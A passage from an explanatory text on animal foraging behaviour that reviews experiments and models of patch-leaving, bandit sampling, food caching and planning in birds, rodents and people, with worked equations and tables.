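Even so, Green estimated that the woodpeckers' intake was more than 94% of the maximum. (He averaged the rates for the different values of $k$ without allowing for the longer visits that go with larger values, but correcting this would change the estimate little.) Leaving after any number of empty holes from two to five gives about 95% of the maximum or more, so a bird can be quite inconsistent and lose little food. Green concluded that researchers should judge foraging by how much food it brings in rather than by how closely it resembles the optimal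 behaviour.

This experiment revealed more about the rule than the chickadee experiment did. Lima reported that the woodpeckers' sampling was more sophisticated than any of the simple mechanisms other researchers had suggested, including a fixed giving-up time. Half the holes in a stocked tree are empty, so a woodpecker that left after any three empty holes in a row would abandon about nine in ten stocked trees before reaching the top. If it applied that limit only until its first find, it would abandon about one in nine.

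The woodpeckers' method can still be a rule of thumb. It requires a rough limit on the initial search and a memory of whether the current tree has yielded anything. Lima suspected that the birds were poor at counting and might have been estimating time instead, so the experiment identified the general form of the rule but not the cue the birds used. It also didn't show how they set the limit. If stocked trees held 6 pieces instead of 12, the best limit under the formula would be 6 empty holes. Birds that match the prediction in different environments have presumably learned something about each one, but they could have adjusted the limit gradually or estimated how many trees were stocked and calculated it from that.

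### Two feeders of unknown quality

In 1978 Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor offered great tits a choice between two feeders that gave food with different probabilities. The birds did not know in advance which was better. Each visit to one feeder gave them information about it but used up a visit they could have made to the other. Mathematicians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit.

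The best choice depends on how many visits are left, because information is useful only if the bird has time to act on it. To find that choice, one starts from the last visit and works backwards. Let $V_n$ be the greatest number of rewards that a bird can expect from its last $n$ visits, given what it has seen so far. With no visits left, $V_0 = 0$. Before that,

$$V_n = \max_i \left\{ p_i\left[1 + V_{n-1}(\text{reward at } i)\right] + (1 - p_i)\,V_{n-1}(\text{blank at } i) \right\}.$$

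Here $p_i$ is the bird's current estimate of the chance of a reward at feeder $i$. Each $V_{n-1}$ is the value of the best continuation after the outcome in brackets, with the estimates updated. If the bird initially considers every payout probability equally likely, its estimate after $s$ rewards and $f$ blanks from a feeder is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$.

For example, suppose a bird knows that one feeder gives food on 60% of visits and has never tried the other. It estimates 50% for the new feeder, so with one visit left it should use the familiar one. With three visits left, it can expect 1.80 rewards from the familiar feeder and 1.78 if it tries the new one first and then chooses optimally. With four visits left, trying the new feeder is better, at 2.43 rewards against 2.40. A reward on the first visit would raise the bird's estimate for the new feeder to two thirds, and if that visit gave nothing,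 the bird could go back to the familiar one.

The calculation grows quickly when both feeders are unknown. Over 100 visits, the rewards and blanks at the two feeders can combine in about 4.6 million ways, and the full solution gives the best choice for each combination with visits left. The great tits sampled both feeders and then settled on the better one at about the point the optimal solution predicted, but they are unlikely to have done anything like this calculation.

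Simple rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose one feeder gives food on half of visits and the other on a fifth, and a bird has 100 visits. If it tries each feeder ten times and then stays with whichever gave food more often, it gets food about 45 times on average. A bird that knew the better feeder from the start would get food 50 times, so this rule achieves at least 90% of what any forager could. Some simple rules do worse. If the bird stays after each visit with food and switches after each visit without it, it gets food only about 38 times.

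Another candidate rule is to alternate between the feeders until one has given food, say, three more times than the other, and then stay with that one. A bird using this rule settles sooner when the feeders differ more, because one builds up a lead faster. An optimal sampler generally does too, so a close match between the birds and the optimal solution does not rule out this simpler rule.

A better test is to change the length of the session. A bird that takes account of the remaining visits should sample for longer in a long session, while one that waits for a fixed lead should sample for the same time whatever the session's length. Even a response to session length would not prove that the bird calculates, since it could have learned to require a larger lead when sessions are usually long.

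### Longer journeys and the choice of currency

Cowie's 1977 experiment tested whether great tits stay longer in each patch when travel takes longer, as the marginal value theorem predicts. His patches were pots of sawdust with pieces of mealworm hidden inside, fixed to artificial trees in an aviary. Each pot had a lid, and Cowie varied the "travel time" by making the lids easy or hard to remove. The birds stayed longer in a pot when the lids were hard to remove. The predicted times fitted the birds' behaviour better once Cowie accounted for the energy they spent travelling and searching.

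Kacelnik (1984) tested the same idea in the field with starlings that were feeding young. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) describes how he trained the parents to collect mealworms from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm. He varied the travel time by changing the distance between the dispenser and the nest. The birds carried larger loads over longer distances.

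How well the model predicted the size of the load depended on the currency. A parent might maximise the energy it delivers per second, or that energy minus what it spends per second. It might instead maximise the energy delivered for each unit of energy spent, which biologists call efficiency. For efficiency, let flying cost $c_f$ units a second and waiting at the patch $c_p$. With gain $g(T)$ from a stay of $T$ seconds and $\tau$ seconds of travel, the bird maximises

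$$\frac{g(T)}{c_p T + c_f \tau} = \frac{1}{c_p}\cdot\frac{g(T)}{T + (c_f/c_p)\,\tau}.$$

This is the ordinary patch problem with the travel time multiplied by $c_f/c_p$. If flying uses four times as much energy per second as waiting, the most efficient bird treats a 20-second journey as if it took 80 seconds.

In the earlier worked example, with 100 units of food in a patch and 20 seconds of travel, a bird that maximises its rate of delivery stays 15 seconds and takes 78 units. If flying uses 1 unit a second and waiting uses a quarter of a unit, a bird that maximises its net rate stays 17 seconds and takes 82 units. A bird that maximises efficiency, the food gained per unit used, stays 24 seconds and takes 91 units. A field experiment could detect differences this large, and Cuthill and colleagues reported that maximising the rate of intake accurately predicted the average number of prey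 the starlings took per visit.

Comparing currencies is a reasonable way to find out what the birds gain from their behaviour. But when a researcher tries several, a good fit with the best one is weaker evidence than a good fit with one chosen in advance. Any rule that lengthens the stay by the right amount would also produce the same loads, so neither Cowie's results nor Kacelnik's show which rule the birds used.

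### A near-optimal result can hide the rule

Kacelnik kept the travel time constant within each session, as did Cuthill in a later laboratory experiment. In those conditions a starling that responds only to its last journey behaves exactly like one that has averaged hundreds of journeys. Cowie had suggested that birds use a "memory window" of recent experience, but had not specified its length.

To separate the two possibilities, Cuthill and colleagues made the length of each journey unpredictable. They kept six wild-caught starlings in individual cages with two perches 1.2 metres apart. To reach a "new" patch, a starling had to fly between the perches either 5 or 60 times, with an equal chance of each. It then hopped on another perch to open a feeder, and each reward took more hops than the last. The first came after 1 hop, the fourth after a total of 14 and the seventh after a total of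 106. The experiment lasted about two weeks, and the analysis used the last six days, when the birds knew the task well.

Journey length varied at random, so the best policy was to take the same number of rewards every time, based on the average journey. The starlings instead consistently took more after a long journey than after a short one, and earlier journeys had no detectable effect.

One possible explanation was that a long journey gave the birds time to empty their crops, the pouches where they store food before digesting it, and make room for more. Cuthill and colleagues tested this with six more starlings and a patch that gave five rewards, one every five hops, and then nothing. These birds took equal numbers of prey after long and short journeys, which was the best policy. Limited crop space should have produced a difference in this experiment too.

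The rule "stay longer after a long journey" makes sense in some environments. Suppose a strong headwind slows every journey for a while, then drops whether or not the bird moves. After a slow journey, the bird can gain by staying longer at the patch, because the wind may have dropped by the time it leaves. Cuthill and colleagues worked out that a bird does better by relying on recent journeys when conditions change over time in this way and successive journeys tend to be alike. If journey lengths are unrelated, or change only when the bird moves to another patch, it should rely on the average length instead.

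A bird may lose little by using the wrong rule. If journeys in the worked example take 5 or 60 seconds at random, a forager that always stays 18 seconds does best, and one that sets each stay by the last journey alone gets about 7% less. When the journeys differ less, at 5 and 20 seconds, the loss is only about 2%.

Green proposed in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory—in 1990* that experimenters ask whether the animal is "answering the same question" as they are. Cuthill's starlings apparently weren't, because the experimenters had asked how long to stay when the next journey is unpredictable, and the birds behaved as if it would resemble the last one. A bird with a one-cue rule would behave this way, but so would a planner with a mistaken belief about how journeys vary. The experiment narrowed down what information the birds used, which their near-optimal loads had not done, but it could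 not settle whether they planned.

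## People, rodents and monkeys: why foragers stay too long

When foragers deviate from the leaving time predicted by the marginal value theorem, they usually stay too long. According to *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (Carmel and Ben-Haim, 2005), more than 75% of the patch-leaving studies that Nonacs reviewed in 2001 contradicted the theorem. Carmel and Ben-Haim classified 26 studies, 24 of them from Nonacs's review. In 19, animals stayed significantly longer than predicted. In four they stayed about as long as predicted, and in three they left too early, at least in rich patches.

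These counts show that foragers tend to stay too long, but not how much intake they lose. The loss can be small even when the delay is long, because intake changes little near its peak.

### A fishing game

Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, used a computer game with 100 players to measure how late people leave a patch and how much they lose by it. Each player fished for 45 minutes at a series of ponds and earned €0.20 per fish. With $n$ fish left in a pond, the next one surfaced after $200/n$ seconds on average, so fishing slowed as a player emptied the pond.

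Ponds held 9.7 fish on average. In one version of the game every pond held 9 or 10, in another the number varied at random, and in two more the fish were clumped, so some ponds had very many and others very few. Moving to a new pond took 25 seconds, or 15 in one of the clumped versions. Each player played only one version and had to learn what the ponds were like by fishing.

Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than the best policy would have. The last two columns of the table show what a player could have earned with a well-chosen giving-up time or fixed stay.

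| Ponds | Travel | Best average stay | Players' average stay | Players' share of maximum intake | Best giving-up time | Best fixed stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 25 s | 100 s | 168 s | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| Random | 25 s | 103 s | 183 s | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Clumped | 25 s | 65 s | 207 s | 73% | 97% | 90% |
| Clumped | 15 s | 47 s | 170 s | 72% | 97% | 89% |

People can plan, yet in every version they earned less than a simple timer would have. The timer had an advantage, though, because its setting already suited the ponds.

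The number of seconds players overstayed is a poor measure of the intake they lost. Players in the random ponds overstayed by 80 seconds and lost 14% of the possible intake, while those in the nearly even ponds overstayed by 68 seconds and lost 16%. Lateness also didn't account for the whole loss. A player who left every nearly even pond after exactly 168 seconds would have lost between 8 and 9%. The rest of the 16% probably came from variation in the stays, both between people and from one pond to the next.

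### What made people leave

Players stayed about 19 seconds longer for each fish they caught, and this figure did not differ significantly between the four versions of the game. Staying longer after a catch works well when some ponds hold many more fish than others, but not when all ponds hold nearly the same number. The same is true for a wasp searching for hosts.

The players seem to have decided when to leave by how much time had passed, rather than by how many fish they had caught. In Hutchinson and colleagues' model, the chance that a player would leave in any given second rose with the time since the last catch, the length of the gap before that catch and the time already spent at the pond. Once the model included these cues, the number of fish caught made no detectable difference, even though the screen displayed it. A player who leaves after a long wait will still stay longer at a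 good pond, because each catch restarts the wait.

Using the same rule everywhere may be a reasonable gamble. In simulations, the best policy for clumped ponds still earned 85% of the maximum in nearly even ponds, while the best policy for nearly even ponds earned only 41% in clumped ones.

About a fifth of departures came within four seconds of a catch, usually after a long wait for it. Hutchinson and colleagues suspected that players had promised themselves to leave after one more fish, so as not to waste the time they had already put in. This is the sunk-cost error (or Concorde fallacy), and it would lengthen a stay, because with four fish left, catching one more takes 50 seconds on average. But only 12 players left this way most of the time, so this can't explain why 96 overstayed. Players may also have left after a catch because it reminded them that they could move.

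The players' tendency to stay longer after success resembles the behaviour of Waage's wasps. In *Humans and Insects Decide in Similar Ways*, Louâpre, van Alphen and Pierre (2010) tested the resemblance with a game in which 80 people searched domes for chests, some of them empty. After opening each chest, players rated their wish to stay in the dome from 0 to 9. A version of Waage's model that adds a small drop in the wish to stay for each empty chest fitted the ratings of 68 players acceptably. As in the fishing game, people behaved much the same whether finds were evenly spread or clumped.

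The ratings are only a rough guide to what drove the players, since having to declare a wish to stay might have affected their choices. The two games also gave opposite results on waiting. As the time since their last find grew, players became slightly less likely to leave in the chest game but more likely to leave in the fishing game, although Louâpre and colleagues cited the fishing study as consistent with their own findings. Their analysis of the chest game also included the number of empty chests. Each of those takes time to open, so the count may account for most of the effect of a fruitless wait.

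### Gerbils that leave on time

Some foragers don't stay too long. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) tested 52 people and 18 gerbils on tasks with similar reward schedules. The people searched a screen for targets that earned money and pressed a button to get a new screen. The gerbils poked their noses into one of two food spouts and could run to the other. In both tasks, a patch started with a 100%, 75% or 50% chance of reward, which then fell exponentially. There was no sign of which chance a patch started with.

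Güldener and colleagues included 42 of the people in their main analyses and split them at the median giving-up time, which is the wait between a forager's last find and its departure. The patient half waited about 10 seconds and the other half about 4. The researchers estimated a forager's intake rate at departure as one divided by its giving-up time. By this measure, the patient people stayed too long, leaving when their rate had fallen well below their overall average. The less patient people left at about the right time in the medium and poor patches and slightly early in the best ones. The gerbils left at the right time or early.

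People who stayed longer in each patch earned less in total, with correlations of −0.72 among those tested in an ordinary laboratory and −0.65 among those tested in a brain-scanning laboratory. The gerbils showed no detectable link. Their average stays differed by at most 8 seconds, compared with 67 seconds among people, so staying longer could have had little effect on their totals.

The measure of intake at departure is crude, because a forager that happens to leave one second after a find appears to be giving up one reward per second, however empty the patch is. The setting also seems to have mattered, since 15 of the 21 patient people came from the scanning laboratory. The comparison shows that overstaying isn't universal, but the difference may come from the tasks as much as from the species.

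It is also hard to tell which rule each species used. Güldener and colleagues concluded that people used an incremental rule and gerbils used a fixed giving-up time. People's stays lengthened by about 3.5 seconds per reward, compared with 2.1 in a simulation where rewards had no influence on the stay. Gerbils' stays lengthened by less than in their simulation, which counts against an incremental rule. But in another analysis in the same paper, each reward cut a gerbil's chance of leaving by 94%, which suggests an incremental rule. That estimate is very imprecise, and a fixed giving-up time that restarts at every find would produce a similar effect.

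### Random variation

The same person or rat will leave identical patches at different times. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalysed data from 39 people collecting milk in a computer game, 29 people collecting berries in another, and eight rats pressing a lever for sugar water. All three groups stayed too long on average. The length of a forager's stays in a given kind of patch typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 50% of the mean, and this spread did not shrink detectably with practice.

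Scholey and colleagues modelled departure as a weighted coin toss at each step:

$$p(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c + Br}}.$$

Here $r$ is the current reward, $B$ is how strongly that reward keeps the forager in the patch, and $c$ is a bias that doesn't depend on reward. With $c = -3$ and $B = 1$, for example, the forager has a 5% chance of leaving when the reward is 6 and a 50% chance when it has fallen to 3. In the first set of models compared, the one that best fit all three datasets had a constant $c$ and a higher $B$ in poor environments than in rich ones.

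The model makes a surprising prediction about the spread. In the two human games, the reward fell exponentially from a starting value $r_0$, so that

$$Br = Br_0e^{-gt} = e^{-g\left(t - \ln(Br_0)/g\right)}.$$

Multiplying $r_0$ or $B$ by $k$ shifts the whole pattern of departures later by $\ln(k)/g$ seconds without widening it, provided the forager rarely leaves immediately. In the milk game, $g$ was 0.075 per second, and the richest patches started at 57.5 units a second against 32.5 for the poorest. Under the random rule, departures from the richest patches should therefore come 7.6 seconds later than from the poorest, with the same spread. The marginal value theorem gives the same difference, so the rule adjusts correctly to a patch's richness without the forager calculating anything.

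People's stays did vary by about the same amount in every kind of patch, even though the averages differed. For the rats, whose reward fell in a straight line, the model predicted that stays would vary more in the rich environment, and they did. These results are good evidence for randomness in the choice itself, though eight rats are a small sample.

Randomness does not explain why the average stay is too long, because the model's average can be shorter than, equal to or longer than the optimum, depending on $B$ and $c$. In the milk game, the model fit best when $B$ was a constant divided by the average reward rate, so that a person in effect compared the current reward with the average as a ratio. A person whose constant is too large will overstay everywhere. Scholey and colleagues suggested a miscalibration of this kind, but that does not explain what causes it.

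Unavoidable variability in when a forager leaves could still give it a reason to aim late. Cash-Padgett and Hayden argued in 2020 that variability contributes to overstaying. In the worked example with 100 units in each patch and 5 seconds of travel, always leaving 4 seconds early reduces intake by about 10%, while always leaving 4 seconds late reduces it by only 4%. A forager that leaves 4 seconds before its target half the time and 4 seconds after it the other half does best to aim for 9.9 seconds instead of 8.6. But aiming later raises its intake by less than 1%, and the extra 1.3 seconds is much shorter than the delays in the fishing game.

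### Impatience for the next reward

A forager that discounts later rewards will undervalue a new patch, because it has to travel there before getting any reward. In the most extreme case, it considers only how long the next item will take to arrive.

When fishing ponds start with nearly equal numbers of fish, a player who moves to a new pond gets the next fish after about 46 seconds, 25 travelling and 21 waiting. Staying put, the player would wait 40 seconds on average if five fish remain and 50 if four remain. A player who knows how many are left and cares only about the next fish will leave when four remain, after about 180 seconds. Maximising the long-run rate means leaving earlier, when six remain, after about 100 seconds, because the second and third fish at a new pond also come quickly. Staying the extra 80 seconds reduces intake by only about 5% from the maximum possible.

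Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that this impatience would produce average stays of 181, 188, 182 and 133 seconds in the four versions of the game, in the order of the table. The players actually stayed 168, 183, 207 and 170 seconds on average, which is much closer to these predictions than to the optimal stays.

Extreme impatience best matches the size of the error in the fishing game, but this explanation has weaknesses. An impatient player should still leave a nearly even pond sooner after each catch, and the players did the reverse. In earlier experiments with predictable waits, people with several sessions of practice came close to maximising their long-run rate. Random waits may make that rate too hard to work out. Hutchinson and colleagues considered the evidence for extreme impatience only suggestive.

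Milder discounting doesn't fit the game well. A constant risk that the game will stop acts like a steady discount on later fish. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that, for this risk to explain the players' behavior, players would have had to believe the game had an even chance of ending within 14 to 36 seconds, which is implausible for a 45-minute session.

Scholey and colleagues reanalysed rat data from a 2019 study by Kane and colleagues, who attributed the overstaying to discounting, a preference for early rewards. Researchers have therefore explained the same rats' behaviour with both discounting and miscalibrated random choice. Data on how long animals stay in a patch will probably not be enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test is to measure the same animal's impatience in a different task.

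### Learning about an unfamiliar environment

A newcomer that expects other patches to be poorer than they are will stay too long, which is reasonable given what it believes. In the worked example, a forager that believes the average is half its true value stays 15.5 seconds instead of 8.6 and loses about 9% of its intake.

Harhen and Bornstein (2023) developed this idea in a model where a forager infers from experience what kinds of patch its environment contains, and discounts future rewards more heavily when it is less sure of that inference. Overstaying can then result from rational inference. This explanation overlaps with the one based on discounting, but here the impatience comes from uncertainty and should ease as the forager learns.

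Some of the fishing results fit. At the same point in a visit, players were 1.6 times as likely to leave a pond reached 45 minutes into the game as one reached after 15 minutes. They also tended to leave sooner if the previous pond had been good, which suggests they used it to judge what else was available. In the chest game, finds in earlier domes also made people more ready to leave the next one.

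Simple inexperience is not a convincing explanation for why the rats overstayed. They trained for five days in each environment before five days of testing, and visited between 87 and 236 patches there. An animal might remain unsure for that long if it expects conditions to change.

### Settling for enough

A forager may not need the highest possible intake. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that meets a minimum requirement. Carmel and Ben-Haim applied this idea to foraging under uncertainty, using info-gap decision theory. In their model, a forager chooses the option that would still meet its needs if its estimates were badly wrong.

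Suppose the forager expects to gain $g_0$ units a minute by staying and $g_1$ by moving. The journey costs $c$ units of energy, $t$ minutes remain, and the forager needs at least $G$ units. The largest proportional shortfall in the expected rate that it can tolerate is

$$a_{\text{stay}} = 1 - \frac{G}{g_0t}, \qquad a_{\text{move}} = 1 - \frac{G + c}{g_1t}.$$

If $g_0 = 4$, $g_1 = 5$, $c = 30$ and $t = 60$, moving should bring in 270 units and staying 240, so a forager that maximises its intake moves. A satisficer that needs only 100 units stays, because it would still get them if the rate of gain fell 58% short of what it expected, compared with 57% if it moved. If it needs 200 units, the figures are 17% for staying and 23% for moving, so it moves too.

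In general, when moving has the higher expected gain, staying is the safer choice only if

$$G < \frac{c\,g_0}{g_1 - g_0}.$$

The model is a better explanation for staying slightly too long than for staying until a patch is nearly useless. If the current patch yields half as much as the alternative, staying is safer only when the forager needs less energy in the remaining time than one journey uses.

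Carmel and Ben-Haim took the 19 studies with long stays as support for satisficing. But they could not measure how much food the animals needed, and inferred that it was low partly because none had died. Some of the animals had unlimited food, while others were on diets that kept them at 80 to 90% of their original weight. Impatience and cautious learning also predict long stays, so the 19 studies do not favour satisficing over either of these explanations.

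In the fishing game, players caught about 1.4 to 1.5 fish a minute in every version, although the best policy would have caught about 24% more in the richest version than in the poorest. Players with a fixed target might produce this result, but so might players who fished the same way in every version, since all four versions had the same average number of fish per pond.

Varying an animal's hunger would be a better test, because a satisficer should leave closer to the optimal time when it needs more food. The gerbils provide limited evidence against this. In the second half of each session, when they had eaten more, they waited longer before giving up, and because they had been leaving early, this brought them closer to the theorem's prediction. They also travelled more slowly, which suggests a general loss of motivation.

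### A running tally

A simple mechanism can produce nearly optimal departures from a stream of finds. Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, adapted a model that neuroscientists use for other decisions. The forager keeps a tally $x$ that starts at zero on arrival, climbs steadily with time and drops with each bit of food. Without noise, and with a suitable unit of time,

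$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha - r(t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the steady climb and $r(t)$ is the rate at which the forager is getting food. It leaves when $x$ reaches a threshold.

In the worked example, let $\alpha$ be 10, the intake rate on arrival at an ordinary patch. The tally is then 10 times the seconds elapsed, minus the food eaten. At 8.6 seconds, the best leaving time according to the theorem, the tally is about 28, so a forager with a threshold of 28 leaves at the best time. The next table shows what happens if the same forager occasionally finds a richer or poorer patch.

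| Food in the patch | Best stay | Stay with the tally |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 6.3 s | 6.7 s |
| 100 units | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| 120 units | 10.4 s | 10.7 s |
| 200 units | 15.5 s | 20.2 s |

The tally adjusts well to small differences but overshoots in the patch with twice the usual food. Even there, the forager is off by nearly 5 seconds but loses only about 4 units on a visit that brings in 173.

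The forager also needs a suitable threshold. With 20 seconds of travel instead of 5, the correct threshold rises from 28 to about 73. In Davidson and El Hady's model, a moving average of past intake adjusts the threshold. The forager still has to know how rich and how large a typical patch is, which it would have to get from evolution or earlier learning. With other settings, the same equation gives a decremental rule.

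In the simulations, noise in the tally made stays more variable but, with this version of the rule, hardly changed their average length. Most simulated foragers left at about the optimal time or slightly before. To reproduce overstaying, Davidson and El Hady had to add a form of satisficing, in which the tally rises more slowly when food is plentiful. A threshold mechanism is therefore compatible with overstaying but does not explain it by itself.

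Brain activity in monkeys shows a similar pattern. In 2011 Hayden, Pearson and Platt recorded from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, while macaques performed a visual foraging task. According to Davidson and El Hady's summary, activity rose as a patch ran down, and the monkey switched patches once the activity reached a threshold. A running tally would produce this pattern, but a planner's estimate of the gain from leaving would also rise as the patch emptied. The recordings therefore fit a threshold rule but don't rule out planning.

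## Squirrels, jays and woodpeckers: storing food for a future the animal may not foresee

A forager that leaves a patch at the right moment is better off within minutes. An animal that caches food, or stores it for later, spends time and energy immediately but may not benefit for months. Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time in autumn. Acorn woodpeckers wedge acorns into holes they have drilled in trees. According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021), some members of the crow family, such as Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers, survive a long, harsh season mainly on food they stored in the previous one.

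Storing food for winter would be good evidence of planning in a person, but an animal could do it with no idea that winter is coming, because ancestors with an urge to bury nuts would have been more likely to survive the winter and pass the urge on. So a full store can't show whether the animal foresaw needing it. The animal's choice of what to store and where to put it, and its response when conditions change, are more informative.

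### Which acorns to bury

Most white oak acorns sprout as soon as they fall and quickly move their nutrients into a thick root, so they keep badly. Red oak acorns stay dormant for longer. *Acorns containing deeper plumule survive better* reports that several rodent species prefer to store red oak acorns. Squirrels might choose acorns that will keep well, or they might bury whatever takes longest to eat. Hadj-Chikh, Steele and Smallwood tested both explanations on grey squirrels in 1996 and found that the squirrels' choices depended on how well the acorns would keep.

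Squirrels can also make a white oak acorn keep for longer by biting out the embryo, the part that would grow into a seedling, before they bury it. At least six squirrel species do this, including the grey squirrel, and they do it more often with large acorns and in years when the trees produce a heavy crop. Removing the embryo is effective, at least when mice do it. *Behavioral adaptation of sympatric rodents to early germination of oak acorns* reports that only 8% of Chinese cork oak acorns germinated after Korean field mice had removed the embryo.

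Steele and colleagues (2006) compared wild-caught grey squirrels with inexperienced ones. Both groups stored more red oak than white oak acorns, and the inexperienced squirrels also removed acorn embryos. A squirrel that has never dug up a sprouted acorn can't have learned from experience that removing the embryo prevents sprouting. It needs only some way to tell the acorns apart and an inherited response to each kind. Older squirrels may come to understand more, but the habit doesn't depend on that understanding.

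Squirrels don't always eat what they store. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* cites a 1989 article by Jacobs, who reported that grey squirrels recovered up to 95% of their nuts. It also cites a 1994 article by Steele and Smallwood, who put the figure as low as 26% in years with a heavy crop. Even an animal that planned ahead might store too much if it didn't know how long the winter would last, so leaving three quarters of the nuts doesn't necessarily show poor planning.

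### How far apart to put the stores

Grey squirrels are scatter-hoarders, meaning they spread their food over many small stores. They can't guard them all, and according to an estimate in the National Wildlife Federation's *Baffling the Bandits*, some squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their stored food to others of their species. Spacing the stores farther apart makes it harder for a thief that has found one nut to find the next, but the owner also has to travel farther.

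A simple model shows how the two costs balance. Suppose a squirrel spreads $n$ nuts evenly in a circle around the tree where it found them, with one nut for every $s^2$ square metres. The circle's radius is then $s\sqrt{n/\pi}$, and the average nut lies two thirds of that distance from the tree. If each nut is worth $V$, thieves take a share $k/s^2$ of the nuts, and each metre of travel costs $c$, the average gain per nut is

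$$G(s) = V\left(1 - \frac{k}{s^2}\right) - \frac{4c}{3}\,s\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}.$$

The last term is the cost of the round trip. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best spacing:

$$s^* = \left(\frac{3Vk}{2c}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The next table uses invented numbers: 100 nuts worth 100 units each, $k = 5$ and a travel cost of 0.1 units a metre.

| Spacing | Share stolen | Average round trip | Gain per nut | Share of maximum |
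|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20% | 38 m | 76.2 | 87% |
| 8 m | 8% | 60 m | 86.2 | 98% |
| 11 m | 4% | 83 m | 87.6 | 100% |
| 15 m | 2% | 113 m | 86.5 | 99% |
| 20 m | 1% | 150 m | 83.7 | 96% |

A squirrel in this example could use any spacing from 8 to 15 metres and lose no more than about 2%. It also has little need to adjust when the value of a nut changes, because the best spacing grows only with the cube root of that value. Doubling the value would raise the best spacing by 26%, to about 14 metres, but a squirrel that kept to 11 metres would lose only about half a percent. An inherited habit of carrying each nut a moderate distance from the last one could therefore do almost as well as calculating the best spacing.

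Real squirrels also have to avoid predators. *Behavioral flexibility vs. rules of thumb*, a study of wild grey squirrels, found that the risk of theft fell with distance from cover, while the long-term risk of predation rose. A squirrel that only maximised distance would protect its food but put itself in more danger, so a workable rule needs at least one more cue, such as the distance to the nearest tree.

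### What sets off hoarding

Whether a store is worth making depends on how well the animal could otherwise feed when it comes back. Suppose a stored item contains $e$ units of energy and has a chance $p$ of still being there. Going back for it takes $r$ seconds and eating it takes $h$. Returning to the store then brings in

$$\frac{pe}{r + ph}$$

units a second on average. If that is less than the animal could get by ordinary foraging, the item was not worth storing. With $e = 10$, $p = 0.8$ and $r = 20$, an item that takes 20 seconds to eat yields 0.22 units a second, while one that takes 60 seconds yields 0.12. An animal that can get 0.15 units a second elsewhere should store only the first kind.

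Wein and Stephens, in *Caching economics* (2011), tested a related but fuller model on captive blue jays. The jays cached more when items took less time to handle and when the habitat was poor, as the calculation suggests they should. But the calculation depends on the rate the jay will face when it returns, and the jay can only experience the present rate. The present rate is a workable substitute if poor conditions tend to last.

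Chickadees and tits appear to use similar cues. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, cite studies in which birds, including Carolina chickadees, marsh tits and tufted titmice, stored more food when their habitat was poor or their body weight was low. They also cite Pravosudov (2003), who found that a moderate, long-term rise in the stress hormone corticosterone increased caching. A light bird has good reason to eat its food immediately, so when it caches more, it isn't just storing leftovers. Low weight and stress probably serve as signs of future shortage, and they are reliable only if one bad week tends to follow another.

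A food shortage alone can't trigger caching, since a bird needs spare food to store. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, note that jays cache mainly in seasons when food is abundant.

Scrub-jays seem insensitive to when they will get stored food back. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, the birds cached about as much in trays returned to them after 1 hour as in trays returned after 25 or 49 hours. They might have valued the food equally at all three delays, or they might not have represented the delays at all. A bird that stores whenever it has food and a suitable place would behave the same way.

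### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

Psychologists usually call future-directed behaviour planning only if the animal acts on a need it doesn't have yet. Science News' *Bird Plans* gives the example of a cat waiting at a mouse hole, which doesn't count because the cat is already hunting. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can plan in this sense.

Raby and colleagues (2007) tested the hypothesis on western scrub-jays. Over six days, each jay spent its mornings in one or the other of two rooms. It always got breakfast in one room and went hungry for the first two hours in the other. The food was powdered, so the jays couldn't store any. On the sixth evening, the jays unexpectedly received whole food and could cache it in both rooms. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the eight birds cached an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In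 a second experiment, each room offered a different breakfast, and the jays preferred to store each food in the room that had lacked it.

The result is hard to explain as a habit strengthened by reward. The jays cached only once, so they had never benefited from recovering food in either room. They were also no longer hungry. But at least two simpler rules would produce the same result.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to store each food where they haven't previously found it. Spreading food this way would protect it from a thief that raids one place. Field observations give this some support, since American crows carried walnuts up to 2 km before caching them and never cached them close to the trees. Amodio and colleagues turned the idea into a mechanism they call compensatory caching, in which the bird gives each site a weight for each food. Finding a food at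 a site lowers its weight there, and the bird stores more of that food at sites where its weight is higher.

Brea and colleagues used a different rule in their computer model. Whenever a simulated bird is hungry near a possible storage site, its tendency to store food there increases. Suppose the tendency starts at 1 in both rooms and increases by 2/3 on each of three hungry mornings. It ends at 3 in the room without breakfast and 1 in the other, which would match the jays' three-to-one preference if they stored food in proportion to the tendency. The 2/3 was invented to fit that preference, but the example shows that a bird can prepare for a hungry morning without imagining it in advance.

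Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and compensatory caching predict opposite behaviour. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation for nine days. In one version, food was present every other day. The next table shows the schedule for birds that found food on the first day.

| Room | Food on the three past visits | Next visit | Food due then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, no, yes | Day 10 | No |
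| B | No, yes, no | Day 11 | Yes |
| C | Yes, no, yes | Day 12 | No |

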